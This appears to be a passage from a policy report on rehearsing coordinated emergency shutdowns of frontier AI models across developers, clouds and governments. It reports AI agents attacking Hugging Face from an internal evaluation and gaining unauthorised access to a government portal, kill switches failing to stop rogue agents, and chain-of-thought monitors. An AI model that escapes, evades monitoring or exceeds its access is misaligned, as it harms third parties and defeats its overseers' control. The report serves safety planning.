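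The second turn came too late to test an early halt. By then the agents had spread so widely that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, and the story had skipped the week in which a fast shutdown might have contained them. Splitting that week into short turns, starting with the first infected data centre, would make players decide while a halt could still work. They would then have to deal with the consequences of any shutdown in the next turn.

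Smith and colleagues describe common themes across the four sessions but do not report how long any decision took or what each group finally recommended. They also slightly changed the scenario and the proposed responses between sessions. The results are therefore useful as a list of missing plans and capabilities, but they can't show whether former senior officials reached a shutdown decision faster than analysts.

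### When a second model replaces the first

Players in three later exercises faced a more ordinary problem, the misuse of a commercial model by criminals. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran the exercises for senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of the Cabinet. RAND published the findings in July 2026.

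The scenario centres on FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer has public funding and political support. Criminals use the model for large-scale cyberattacks. The government could pressure the developer, but it would have to admit that its own oversight had failed and damage a company it had promoted as a national asset. A regulator with the legal power to stop the model might hesitate for the same reasons. This is a weakness in any plan that leaves the decision to a government with a stake in the company.

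During the crisis, the officials also knew only what the developer chose to tell them about how dangerous the model was. They had no trustworthy way to check this information, and the company had an interest in playing down the risk. RAND suggests that governments use public funding and procurement to obtain more information. Governments would have to write those conditions into contracts beforehand, because they have less to bargain with once they have paid.

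The second turn introduces an open-weight competitor that is just as capable and has few safeguards. Any government control over FlowGPT no longer solves the problem, because criminals can switch to a model that nobody can withdraw. Stopping FlowGPT might still slow some attackers, but it would also take the model away from legitimate users. The officials' proposals for protecting infrastructure included restricting access to the AI model and simulating attacks on critical systems to find weaknesses.

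This makes FlowGPT a good test of whether a shutdown remains worthwhile after the first provider has complied. A drill that ends when one company confirms its halt would miss users' move to another model. The organisers could make the exercise harder by having the second model belong to a commercial rival instead of being openly released. The players would then have to persuade a company to withdraw a product because customers had switched to it from a competitor's, which is harder than asking the company to fix its own flaw.

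Participants wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly, because negotiations were too slow during the simulated crisis. They disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. Sharing only with allies protects secrets but may leave out a country whose companies run the same model. According to RAND's summary, officials spent time debating what kind of crisis they were facing. The summary doesn't include a figure for the delay.

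### Games in which rivals could agree to pause

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI. Its players can represent rival developers and negotiate a pause, which the CISA and RAND exercises did not ask anyone to do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams represent governments, normally those of the United States and China, and two represent technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each team chooses its actions without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then reveals the results together. Teams may also act in secret.

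The goal is to build an AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. When a team is ready to deploy such a system, the facilitator usually offers the team the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team in the 43 games took it. Many players knew the dangers well, and in at least ten games more than half of the players already worked in AI development or governance. Company teams often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners on safety near the end.

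Players did pause earlier in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that outcomes were frequently better when players stopped development before reaching the most advanced systems and used the time to check safety, though they add that such caution may be less realistic. Players were probably more willing to pause early because they were giving up a possible advantage, whereas a team that pauses at the end gives up a finished system while its rivals may be one turn behind.

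Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the final system jointly. In the version of the rules that tests such agreements, the facilitator asks each team privately whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder when teams have put more effort into verification, but at least one team with significant research capacity usually cheats. In one typical example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret.

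Real companies would watch one another for signs of cheating, so better monitoring could both make cheating harder and give honest companies less reason to suspect their rivals. However, players rarely made audits a priority.

Governments often started negotiating near the end of the game, and under time pressure they usually failed to agree on terms. When they did sign an agreement, defections often led to conflict in the closing minutes. The best results came from trust built over several years and treaties with strict verification. Cooperation between companies usually required a government to step in, either by forming a public-private partnership or by taking a company over.

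The game is a poor guide to the speed of an emergency shutdown because each turn represents about two years. A team that agrees to pause is making a long-term strategic choice. The rules also reward teams for gaining power, and a dice roll helps decide whether the final system is safe. The game barely represents the lawsuits and public anger that would give a company reasons to stop if its product were already injuring people.

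The evidence about what players did also has limits. Three facilitators designed the game, ran the sessions and helped write the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Their statement that no team delayed deployment is clear enough to be useful, but they don't give an exact count of the games with an agreement or of the agreements that broke down. They also exclude the newer games, in which players could draw on a structured set of policies for governing advanced AI. Players might adopt a pause agreement more often when they are given one than when they have to invent it.

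### The missing rehearsal between rivals

There is no known public record of rival AI developers rehearsing a joint halt, even as a tabletop exercise. Companies may have held one without disclosing it, since they have little reason to publicize their weaknesses. The closest public precedent is the CISA series, which brought AI companies together to discuss incidents, but its stated objectives did not include a halt.

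Other events of 2025 and 2026 do not fill the gap. On 8 April 2025, a US policy group ran a crisis simulation on AI risks and future conflict at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes it as a hands-on exercise for the participants. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had confirmed its own teams work through possible emergencies. Part of the wider planning at AI companies concerns how to educate Congress after a disaster, which would not help an engineer stop a model.

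OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked to Anthropic, Google and other developers about pausing development, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, a People Matters reprint of an Associated Press story from September 2026. The story does not say whether they discussed who would give the order, how soon each company would stop or how the others would check that it had, so the talks can't count as a rehearsal.

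Chatham House, a London research institute, has proposed that companies work with governments and one another on synchronised responses to agreed danger signs, including model shutdowns. It separately recommends scenario exercises for decision-makers. It also advises governments to draft crisis agreements in advance, because negotiating from scratch takes too long. A tabletop exercise could test such a draft before anyone has to sign it.

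RAND's two-hour format would be enough for a first attempt if the players were the duty officers and executives who can stop a model. The organisers could borrow the simultaneous choices from Intelligence Rising by having each company write down privately what it would halt, on what evidence, and whether it would wait for the others. Reading the answers aloud only after everyone had finished would keep the companies from copying whoever spoke first.

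## What developers rehearse alone, and two real withdrawals of a model

A joint halt is complete only when the slowest company has stopped, so it depends on how well each developer can stop its own models. Developers publish little about this ability, but the Future of Life Institute has asked them about it in three surveys since 2025. Two withdrawals of models already in public use also provide some evidence: OpenAI's rollback of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 and Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

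### Answers to one survey question

The institute asks companies which of five elements of emergency response they have in place. The two technical elements are the ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and the ability to restrict a capability, such as web browsing, worldwide. To claim either one, a company must have tested it successfully in the past year, including on the copies its own staff use. The other three concern people and procedures.

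Five of the nine companies in the summer 2026 edition returned the survey. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, ticked all five boxes. OpenAI answered in prose, so the table below shows the boxes that most closely match its text. The last column gives xAI's answers from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 survey, because xAI did not return the latest one.

| Element | Z.ai, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 | xAI, 2025 |
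|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide rollback within 12 hours, tested in the past year | Ticked | Can roll back "rapidly"; no time limit given | Ticked |
| Worldwide restriction of a capability, tested in the past year | Ticked | Can restrict functions; no test mentioned | Ticked |
| Full live drill or simulation in the past year | Ticked | Not mentioned | Not ticked |
| Written plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock roster | Ticked | Formal plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations | Not ticked |
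| 24-hour protocol and contacts for reaching government agencies | Ticked | Not mentioned | Not ticked |

Anthropic chose "Other" and pointed to its published policies and compliance documents. Google DeepMind and Meta answered other parts of the survey, but the Future of Life Institute printed no answer from either company to this question. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey. Only one of the nine companies claimed in this survey to have held a full drill in the past year. A missing answer is weak evidence that a company held no drill, since a lawyer may have advised against answering.

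The answers have changed little since 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai ticked every box except the one for the drill in the summer of that year, and by the winter edition it claimed that too. OpenAI submitted nearly the same text each time, but in the summer it described its protocols for AI safety incidents as work in progress alongside its formal plans. By the winter edition it counted them among those plans, which suggests they had become more settled.

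All of these answers are self-reported. Z.ai told the institute that it had not commissioned independent safety testing before releasing its model, and it has not published a safety framework, so outsiders have little to check its claims against. The institute's reviewers credited it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" but gave it an overall grade of D-. Because Z.ai publishes the weights of its main GLM models, even a successful 12-hour rollback would change only the copies that Z.ai runs itself.

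It is hard to know what Z.ai did because the institute's drill option reads "full live emergency response drill/simulation". A company could tick that box after stopping real traffic or after a simulation in which nothing stopped. It could also pass the rollback test by replacing a little-used model when traffic was low. An organiser would learn much more by asking for the date, the system involved and the measured time.

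Staffing may explain some of the gaps. In its 2025 answers, xAI listed four full-time technical safety staff. If they alone covered all 168 hours of the week, one at a time, each would be on duty for 42 hours before doing any other work. A company can share the duty with its ordinary operations engineers, as many software firms do, but those engineers need training to recognise an AI emergency and authority to act on it.

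A developer can also have a government contact without having a duty to use it. The summer 2025 survey included a question on whether companies had a written policy requiring them to tell the authorities when a model exceeded their own limit for unacceptable risk. Z.ai said it had to notify a regulator. OpenAI and xAI said they had no such requirement, though California's reporting law has since come into force.

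The survey measures preparation for a halt that one company orders and carries out alone. None of the five elements involves another AI company. A developer could meet all five without knowing whom to call at a rival, or whether the cloud company hosting its model would obey the same incident commander.

### OpenAI's exercises and its automatic brake

In October 2026, after the survey, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams "discuss and work through" possible scenarios. This sounds close to a tabletop exercise. Staff may also practise with real controls, but the statement gives no evidence of that.

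The same Axios report, which Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), describes wider planning among executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* adds another possible cause, a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test. Anthropic declined to comment.

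Most of this planning concerns the political aftermath. The planners assume that Democrats in Congress would quickly try to shut AI down but would struggle to do it. That planning is useful to lobbyists, but the loss of internet access in the scenario is more pressing for engineers, because a shutdown that relies on remote commands and online messaging might fail in the emergency that the executives expect.

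OpenAI is also trying to take people out of the most urgent decisions. After the attack on Hugging Face, it overhauled its response system and now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", Axios reported. An AI monitor watches the agents' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces. This goes further than the company's 30-minute response rule.

If OpenAI achieves that goal, its discussion exercises will cover less of what happens in a severe emergency. Staff would still decide when to restart, what to tell customers and whether to warn other companies. But the halt would depend on whether the monitor detected the danger and whether the command worked, which OpenAI can learn only by triggering the system. Tom's Hardware mentions a startup that had to pause testing because its kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent. A team that had only discussed such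 a scenario would probably have assumed that the switch worked.

### Plans that outsiders can check

In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for advanced AI, graded what five American developers had published about containing a model that tries to escape human control. It found that few of their containment protocols were ready for an emergency, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

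Guidelight based its grades on six practices from its own standard, including monitoring what models do inside the company, suspending work when suspicious behaviour increases, and having independent experts check the controls. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, followed by Google and xAI, with Anthropic and Meta last.

Anthropic's position is surprising because the Future of Life Institute had given it the highest overall grade a month earlier, but the two organisations were grading different things. The institute gave Anthropic credit for research, governance and openness across 37 indicators, while Guidelight looked for what the company would do after detecting a model misbehaving. A developer can publish long reports on how it tests a model for dangerous behaviour and still say little about who would turn the model off. In the institute's survey, Anthropic answered the emergency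 question by referring readers to its policies.

OpenAI's lead also calls for some caution, because part of its score reflects how it responded to incidents, and a company with fewer public incidents would have had fewer chances to earn that credit. Guidelight credited OpenAI with suspending work, including internal development and training, after several safety incidents, and with describing the steps it required before restarting. But Guidelight found no formal public plan for future incidents. Even so, stopping a real training run is better evidence that a company can stop work than an unused policy is.

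OpenAI told TechCrunch that it has a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work, limiting its release or taking it offline, and that it has used that process. Guidelight based its grades only on public material, so a low grade does not prove that a company lacks internal controls. Secrecy is sometimes sensible because a detailed description of a shutdown system could help an attacker or a model evade it. Companies can still publish the parts that rivals would need in a joint halt. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that a plan should settle in advance who has authority to take a model offline and at what threshold. Publishing those two details would not tell an attacker much about how to defeat the controls.

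### Rolling back GPT-4o in April 2025

In its survey answers, OpenAI cites one real event as evidence that its rollback works. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It then restored the earlier version.

OpenAI described the timing in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

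| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
| By Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the model is not behaving as they intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback |
| About 24 hours later | The rollback is complete |

About four days passed between the end of the release and the end of the rollback, and the rollback itself took only one of them. Even if OpenAI had been able to replace the model instantly on Monday, the faulty version would still have been in full use for about three days, because it took that long to notice the problem and become sure of it.

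Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI had no test for flattery. A rollback drill would not have revealed any of this, because the people running it would have known from the start which model to replace.

The 24 hours are also twice the 12-hour limit in the Future of Life Institute's question. OpenAI did not tick that box and promised only a "rapid" rollback in its written answer, so it made no false claim. But the event doesn't show that OpenAI could meet the limit. It also happened more than a year before the summer 2026 survey, so it doesn't count as a test within the past 12 months.

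OpenAI's rollback took a day, and the company said it took its time to keep the service stable. Replacing a model means moving traffic to another version without interrupting millions of conversations. Blocking access to a dangerous model requires no replacement and could be much faster. ChatGPT kept running throughout the rollback, so the episode doesn't show how long a halt would take.

The change to the model's instructions is more relevant to an emergency. OpenAI made it within hours of recognising the problem, before starting the slower repair. A developer facing a more serious fault could likewise restrict what the model can do first, then remove it. But new instructions work only if the model follows them. OpenAI could reasonably hope for that from a model that was too eager to please, but a model working against its developer would be unlikely to comply.

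The public rollback also would not have stopped copies inside the company. The agents that later attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation, so restoring an earlier version of ChatGPT would not have affected them. This is why the institute asked specifically about internal deployments. OpenAI did not say in its answer whether its rollback covered them.

### Suspending Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

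According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security under an export-control directive. The suspension lasted about 18 days. Anthropic had built Fable 5 as a successor, with added safeguards, to Mythos, a system that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks without human help. Mythos found thousands of such flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and some runs cost less than $50.

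This resembles Miotti's proposed ChatGPT drill, but the drill would last a few minutes, while customers in June went without Fable 5 for more than two weeks. The department also used a power over exports, which exists to control what technology reaches foreign buyers, rather than an emergency procedure that both sides had practised.

Because of the order, Anthropic's leaders did not have to decide whether to halt. The company still had to read the order, work out which products and customers it covered, and close access. Officials had to decide that the model was dangerous enough to suspend, and any time they spent deciding came before the company's response time began.

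The 18 days don't measure how quickly Anthropic carried out the order. A company could end access in ten minutes and keep the model offline for weeks, or take two days to end access and restore it on the third. To measure the speed, an investigator would have to compare when Anthropic received the order with when the last customer lost access.

That last customer might not be using Anthropic's own service. Large developers also sell their models through cloud platforms, each with its own controls and staff. Suppose a developer closes its website and programming interface an hour after an order arrives, but one cloud platform takes three hours and another takes seven because the message reaches the wrong team. The halt has taken seven hours, whatever the developer announced after the first hour. Even a suspension by one developer may therefore require several organisations to act together.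 The records of such a suspension would be more useful for planning a joint halt than another discussion exercise.

The withdrawal probably disrupted customers less than withdrawing an older model would. Fable 5 had been public only for days, so few businesses could have built essential services around it, and most could go back to whatever they had used before. After a year, customers may have written software that depends on a model's particular behaviour, and they may no longer have staff who can do the work without it.

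OpenAI could decide for itself when a corrected version of GPT-4o was ready, but Anthropic was under a government directive and presumably needed the department's agreement to lift the suspension. A company rehearsing for such an order would need to practise showing officials that a model was safe to restore, which, unlike suspending it, takes evidence and negotiation.

Later the same year, the US government applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol model. It had then restricted models from two direct competitors, but one after the other, so the companies did not have to stop at the same time. If a government suspends one model and later finds the same danger in another, the second keeps running in the meantime. A government also has no direct authority over a model that a foreign company runs abroad, so an export-control order to Anthropic could not have halted an equally capable Chinese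 system.

### From one company to several

OpenAI knew that the flattery came from its own update, and it had an earlier version without the problem. In an emergency that affected several developers, a company might not know the cause or have a safe version to return to. If researchers found a way to make many models write dangerous computer code, each company would have to test its own models to find out whether they were affected. Some might have the same weakness in every version they could return to, and would have to close the service instead of rolling it back.

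Developers might not even agree that the event was an emergency. Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalating a risk. One company's rules might call for a shutdown when another's call for a meeting the next morning. A withdrawal by a single company doesn't reveal this difference, because everyone works under the same rules.

Customers can also switch to another model when only one company stops. During the Fable 5 suspension, they could use an earlier Claude model or buy from OpenAI or Google. If all the leading developers stopped together, a hospital or bank that had arranged a second supplier would lose both suppliers. Multiplying the losses from one withdrawal by the number of companies would therefore understate the losses from a joint halt.

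The movement of customers also creates a problem if companies shut down at different times, because some users of each company that stops will move to those still running. The last company would face the heaviest demand just when it was supposed to be shutting down, and its engineers might be dealing with an overload. It would also be earning more than usual, which gives it a reason to ask for more time.

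Even if every company were as capable as OpenAI was in April 2025, the group would be slower than a single company. Suppose that each of five developers is equally likely to take any time between 12 and 36 hours to roll back a model, and that their times are independent. One company takes 24 hours on average and finishes within that time in half of all cases. All five do so in only one case in 32, or about 3%, and the slowest takes 32 hours on average. The range is invented, and companies might narrow it by practising together. An organiser cannot work out the real range from one company's 24-hour rollback, because that is a single data point.

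## How rival developers would warn one another

Before several developers can shut down their systems together, whoever notices the danger has to tell the others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already have a channel for exchanging safety information. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share what they learn about the risks of advanced models. They built the channel mainly to prepare for future dangers, and the Forum's public accounts do not show how quickly it could carry an urgent warning.

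### What the Forum's members may share

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, describes three categories of information that members can share under the agreement. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards). The second is intelligence on attempts to break into models or manipulate them. The third is dangerous capabilities, including hacking, help with biological weapons and the ability to act autonomously.

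A warning that a model has escaped doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The threats category covers attacks on models, not attacks by them. Autonomy counts as a dangerous capability, but a company whose agent is loose on a rival's servers needs to report an event rather than a capability. A sensible lawyer would probably allow the warning. An exercise could measure how long the lawyer takes to decide, and members could then remove the delay by naming this case in the agreement.

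The agreement also restricts recipients to using the information for safety and security. The brief lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models safely, responding to incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal policies, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. Under incident response, members may prepare procedures for specific threats in advance. If Google told OpenAI about a new way to hijack agents, for example, OpenAI could write a shutdown plan for that attack and rehearse it.

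However, OpenAI would not have to stop anything. The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement include no duty to halt and no deadline for members to reply.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. This is evidence that rivals can share sensitive material without their lawyers blocking it. But unlike an emergency warning, a collection of jailbreaks can wait a few days, and the report gives no delivery times.

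The channel also has limited membership. It includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run three of the largest clouds, so it reaches hosts as well as developers. But it leaves out xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, as well as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. The February report announced plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies.

In June, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). That is true for the six members, but a company outside the group has no such relationship to build on. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance announced a new channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, for intelligence on threats from AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE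 Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). With several channels in use, one company could post a warning where another's duty officer isn't looking.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's brief separates three activities that people often treat as one.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once a company has identified an incident |
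| Direction | Between many parties | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |

A warning meant to start a joint halt combines features of all three. It goes to rivals, a specific event triggers it, and the recipients need it immediately. The brief does not describe such a warning. In the brief, the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead the response, perhaps with help from outside lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors, government agencies or industry bodies. It does not list rival developers among these helpers, although the Forum could act as the industry body that passes on the message.

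The brief also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a forum exposes them to reporting duties. Similar legal concerns could delay an urgent warning, because a company's lawyers may want to check whether the message admits liability before anyone sends it. Organisers of a functional exercise should therefore include the lawyers and record how long their review takes. A short message with wording agreed beforehand would give them less to check.

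### Deadlines in days, halts in minutes

The legal deadlines described earlier apply to a company's first report to the authorities. The longest is 15 days, because the EU's code of practice allows more time for less serious incidents. Under the code, companies must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute.

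| Rule | Time allowed for the first report | In minutes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 1,440 |
| EU code, shortest deadline | 2 days | 2,880 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 4,320 |
| EU code, longest deadline | 15 days | 21,600 |

The 300-minute joint halt in the earlier three-provider example would fit into California's 24 hours more than four times.

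A real incident can be over within hours. On 20 September 2026, an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). If that model had been attacking another company, a report the next day would have met California's deadline but come too late to help stop the attack.

The Forum argues that reporting deadlines should leave enough time for thorough analysis, because rushed companies will file unreliable reports. This is reasonable for a document that regulators will use to judge what went wrong, but a warning to other providers can be much less complete. The sender needs to state what it has seen, which systems may be affected and what it has already stopped, and it can send corrections later. A company that has rehearsed only its legal report may spend the first hour collecting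 details that its rivals don't yet need.

Governments may shorten the legal deadlines. Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal in June, as Fladgate reports. The government called the disclosure of the incident inadequate. In November it announced plans for a law requiring AI companies to notify it of incidents rapidly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The announcement didn't include a deadline in hours. Even a one-hour deadline would help rival developers only if the government passed the warning on.

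### Why competition law treats a halt differently from a warning

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that an agreement among AI developers to slow down could look like a deal between competitors to restrict output or delay innovation. Withdrawing products at the same time restricts output more directly, because customers can't switch to another company in the group.

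A brief halt to contain an attack would be much easier to justify on safety grounds than an open-ended slowdown, but companies could abuse an emergency agreement. Suppose four developers have stopped because of a shared flaw, and a fifth proves that its new model doesn't have it. If the other four insist that the new model stay offline until they catch up, the halt has become a way to protect their sales.

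One developer could send another evidence of a dangerous flaw with some confidence that doing so is legal, but the two would have less protection if they promised each other to shut down their systems. In 2014, US competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information, such as the technical signs of an attack and measures to defend against it, were unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this statement does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development, their output or the timing of releases.

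In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow waiver from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed the proposal but said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to work together on safety, Business Today reported. Agreeing to withdraw their products together would go further than most safety work, and his reply doesn't settle whether they could lawfully do so.

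Within days, four consumers sued, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI unlawfully agreed to slow AI development, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that his company wouldn't wait for one. The allegation is unproven, but a private lawsuit is a risk even when regulators don't object.

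Federal officials have mostly been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest firms from competition. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), a competition lawyer likewise argues that companies have more room to cooperate than the dispute suggests.

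It is also unclear how much antitrust protection the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a limited waiver for developing joint safety standards, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The waiver might be too narrow to cover an emergency halt, while the exemption would cover far more than that. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

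Organisers can hold a first exercise before they have the answer. A tabletop or functional exercise takes no product off the market, so its main legal risk is that participants reveal prices, customers or launch plans, which a competition lawyer in the room could prevent. A live drill in which rivals withdrew their chatbots at the same minute would be riskier, so the organisers could first ask the Justice Department about it through its business-review process, which lets companies ask about planned collaborations. Companies would also need to ask in advance about a real shutdown, because there would be no time for a review during an emergency.

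Until then, the most cautious design would have each company decide alone. The sender would share its evidence and say what it had stopped, without asking for a promise in return. This follows Mondaq's advice to limit sensitive exchanges and preserve independent decision-making. But no company could rely on the others to stop, which a joint halt requires. A government order to every provider, as in Miotti's design, would remove much of the conflict between deciding independently and stopping together.

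### A standards body and other new promises

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The founders hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they first wanted federal oversight but now plan to model the body on FINRA, the organisation through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers.

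According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for how developers report safety incidents, spell out how they should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. It does not expect Meta and many developers of open models to be part of the first round of evaluations.

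None of these functions includes coordinating a halt. The rules on incident reports come closest, since they could establish a common vocabulary and a list of contacts. The authority could also make emergency exercises part of its standards and have auditors check the results. Its founders would have to add that task. A drill that left out Meta and the developers of open models would cover only part of the industry.

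On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. At a later meeting with officials, they set dates for carrying it out, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. These steps could improve each company's own controls, but the reported milestones do not include a joint exercise.

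The second agreement, made in Paris on 9 November, addresses the problem more directly. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. The declaration calls rapid alert systems essential and recognises the value of companies promptly telling one another about serious failures of control, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. It sets no deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

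OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, a European developer outside the Forum, signed the declaration. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China. An organiser could invite the signatories to the first test of an alert system, because they have already accepted the system's purpose. The organiser would also have to invite Google to include all three companies behind the planned standards authority.

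The US-China channel for AI incidents, which the United States announced in September 2026, is the relevant link for a danger that involves both countries. A call between the two governments would still leave several steps before a shutdown. If an American developer found its model running in a Chinese data centre, the warning might have to pass from the company to a US official, then to a Chinese official, and then to the data centre's operator. If each of the three handovers took 40 minutes, the warning would take two hours to reach anyone able to stop the model.

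Organisers could test that route with a harmless message that asks the final recipient to reply with a code. They should send it outside office hours in at least one of the two capitals and include a technical term that needs translating. Timing only the call between governments would miss the delays at either end.

### Exchanging plans before an emergency

A faster channel won't help much if each recipient is waiting for a different signal before it acts. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file if-then plans in advance in a Scenario Response Registry kept by a public authority. For each imagined emergency, they would state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use.

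Mengesha bases part of his case on experiments on climate cooperation. When players didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay, their investment in preventing the catastrophe collapsed, even though they would have preferred to cooperate. He argues that uncertainty about how others will respond makes each player expect less from joint action. The comparison with AI developers is loose, since developers have different resources, legal duties and rivals, but it does explain why knowing a competitor's plan could matter even if the plan isn't binding.

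Comparing the filings could expose a deadlock before it happens. Suppose three developers filed these plans for a flaw that may affect all their models.

| Developer | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| A | Another developer confirms that it has stopped | Stop within 30 minutes |
| B | A confirms that it has stopped | Stop within 30 minutes |
| C | Its own tests reproduce the flaw | Stop within 60 minutes |

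If C's tests don't reproduce the flaw, A and B wait for each other and nobody stops, even though each plan sounds responsible alone. A could break the deadlock by agreeing to act on verified evidence from B, without waiting for B to stop. The registry's staff could find this problem in an afternoon, whereas a live drill would have to bring three services close to shutdown to reveal it.

Companies have reasons to keep their plans vague. Mengesha notes that ambiguity preserves their bargaining power and that precise triggers limit managers' discretion. He suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing resources or government contracts. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act on their own trigger. A bond would make empty promises more expensive, but it could encourage companies to choose triggers so extreme that they would almost never have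 to act.

The registry could restrict access to the plans to help protect security secrets. Filing with a public authority also looks less like collusion than negotiating directly with a competitor, though companies would still need legal advice before changing their plans to match one another's. Mengesha wants to use lessons from drills and real incidents to update the list of scenarios. Drills could reveal whether a company can carry out the plan it filed. If a company promises to stop its systems within 30 minutes of a warning but takes 20 minutes to open it, only 10 minutes remain to act on it.

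### What a channel test should record

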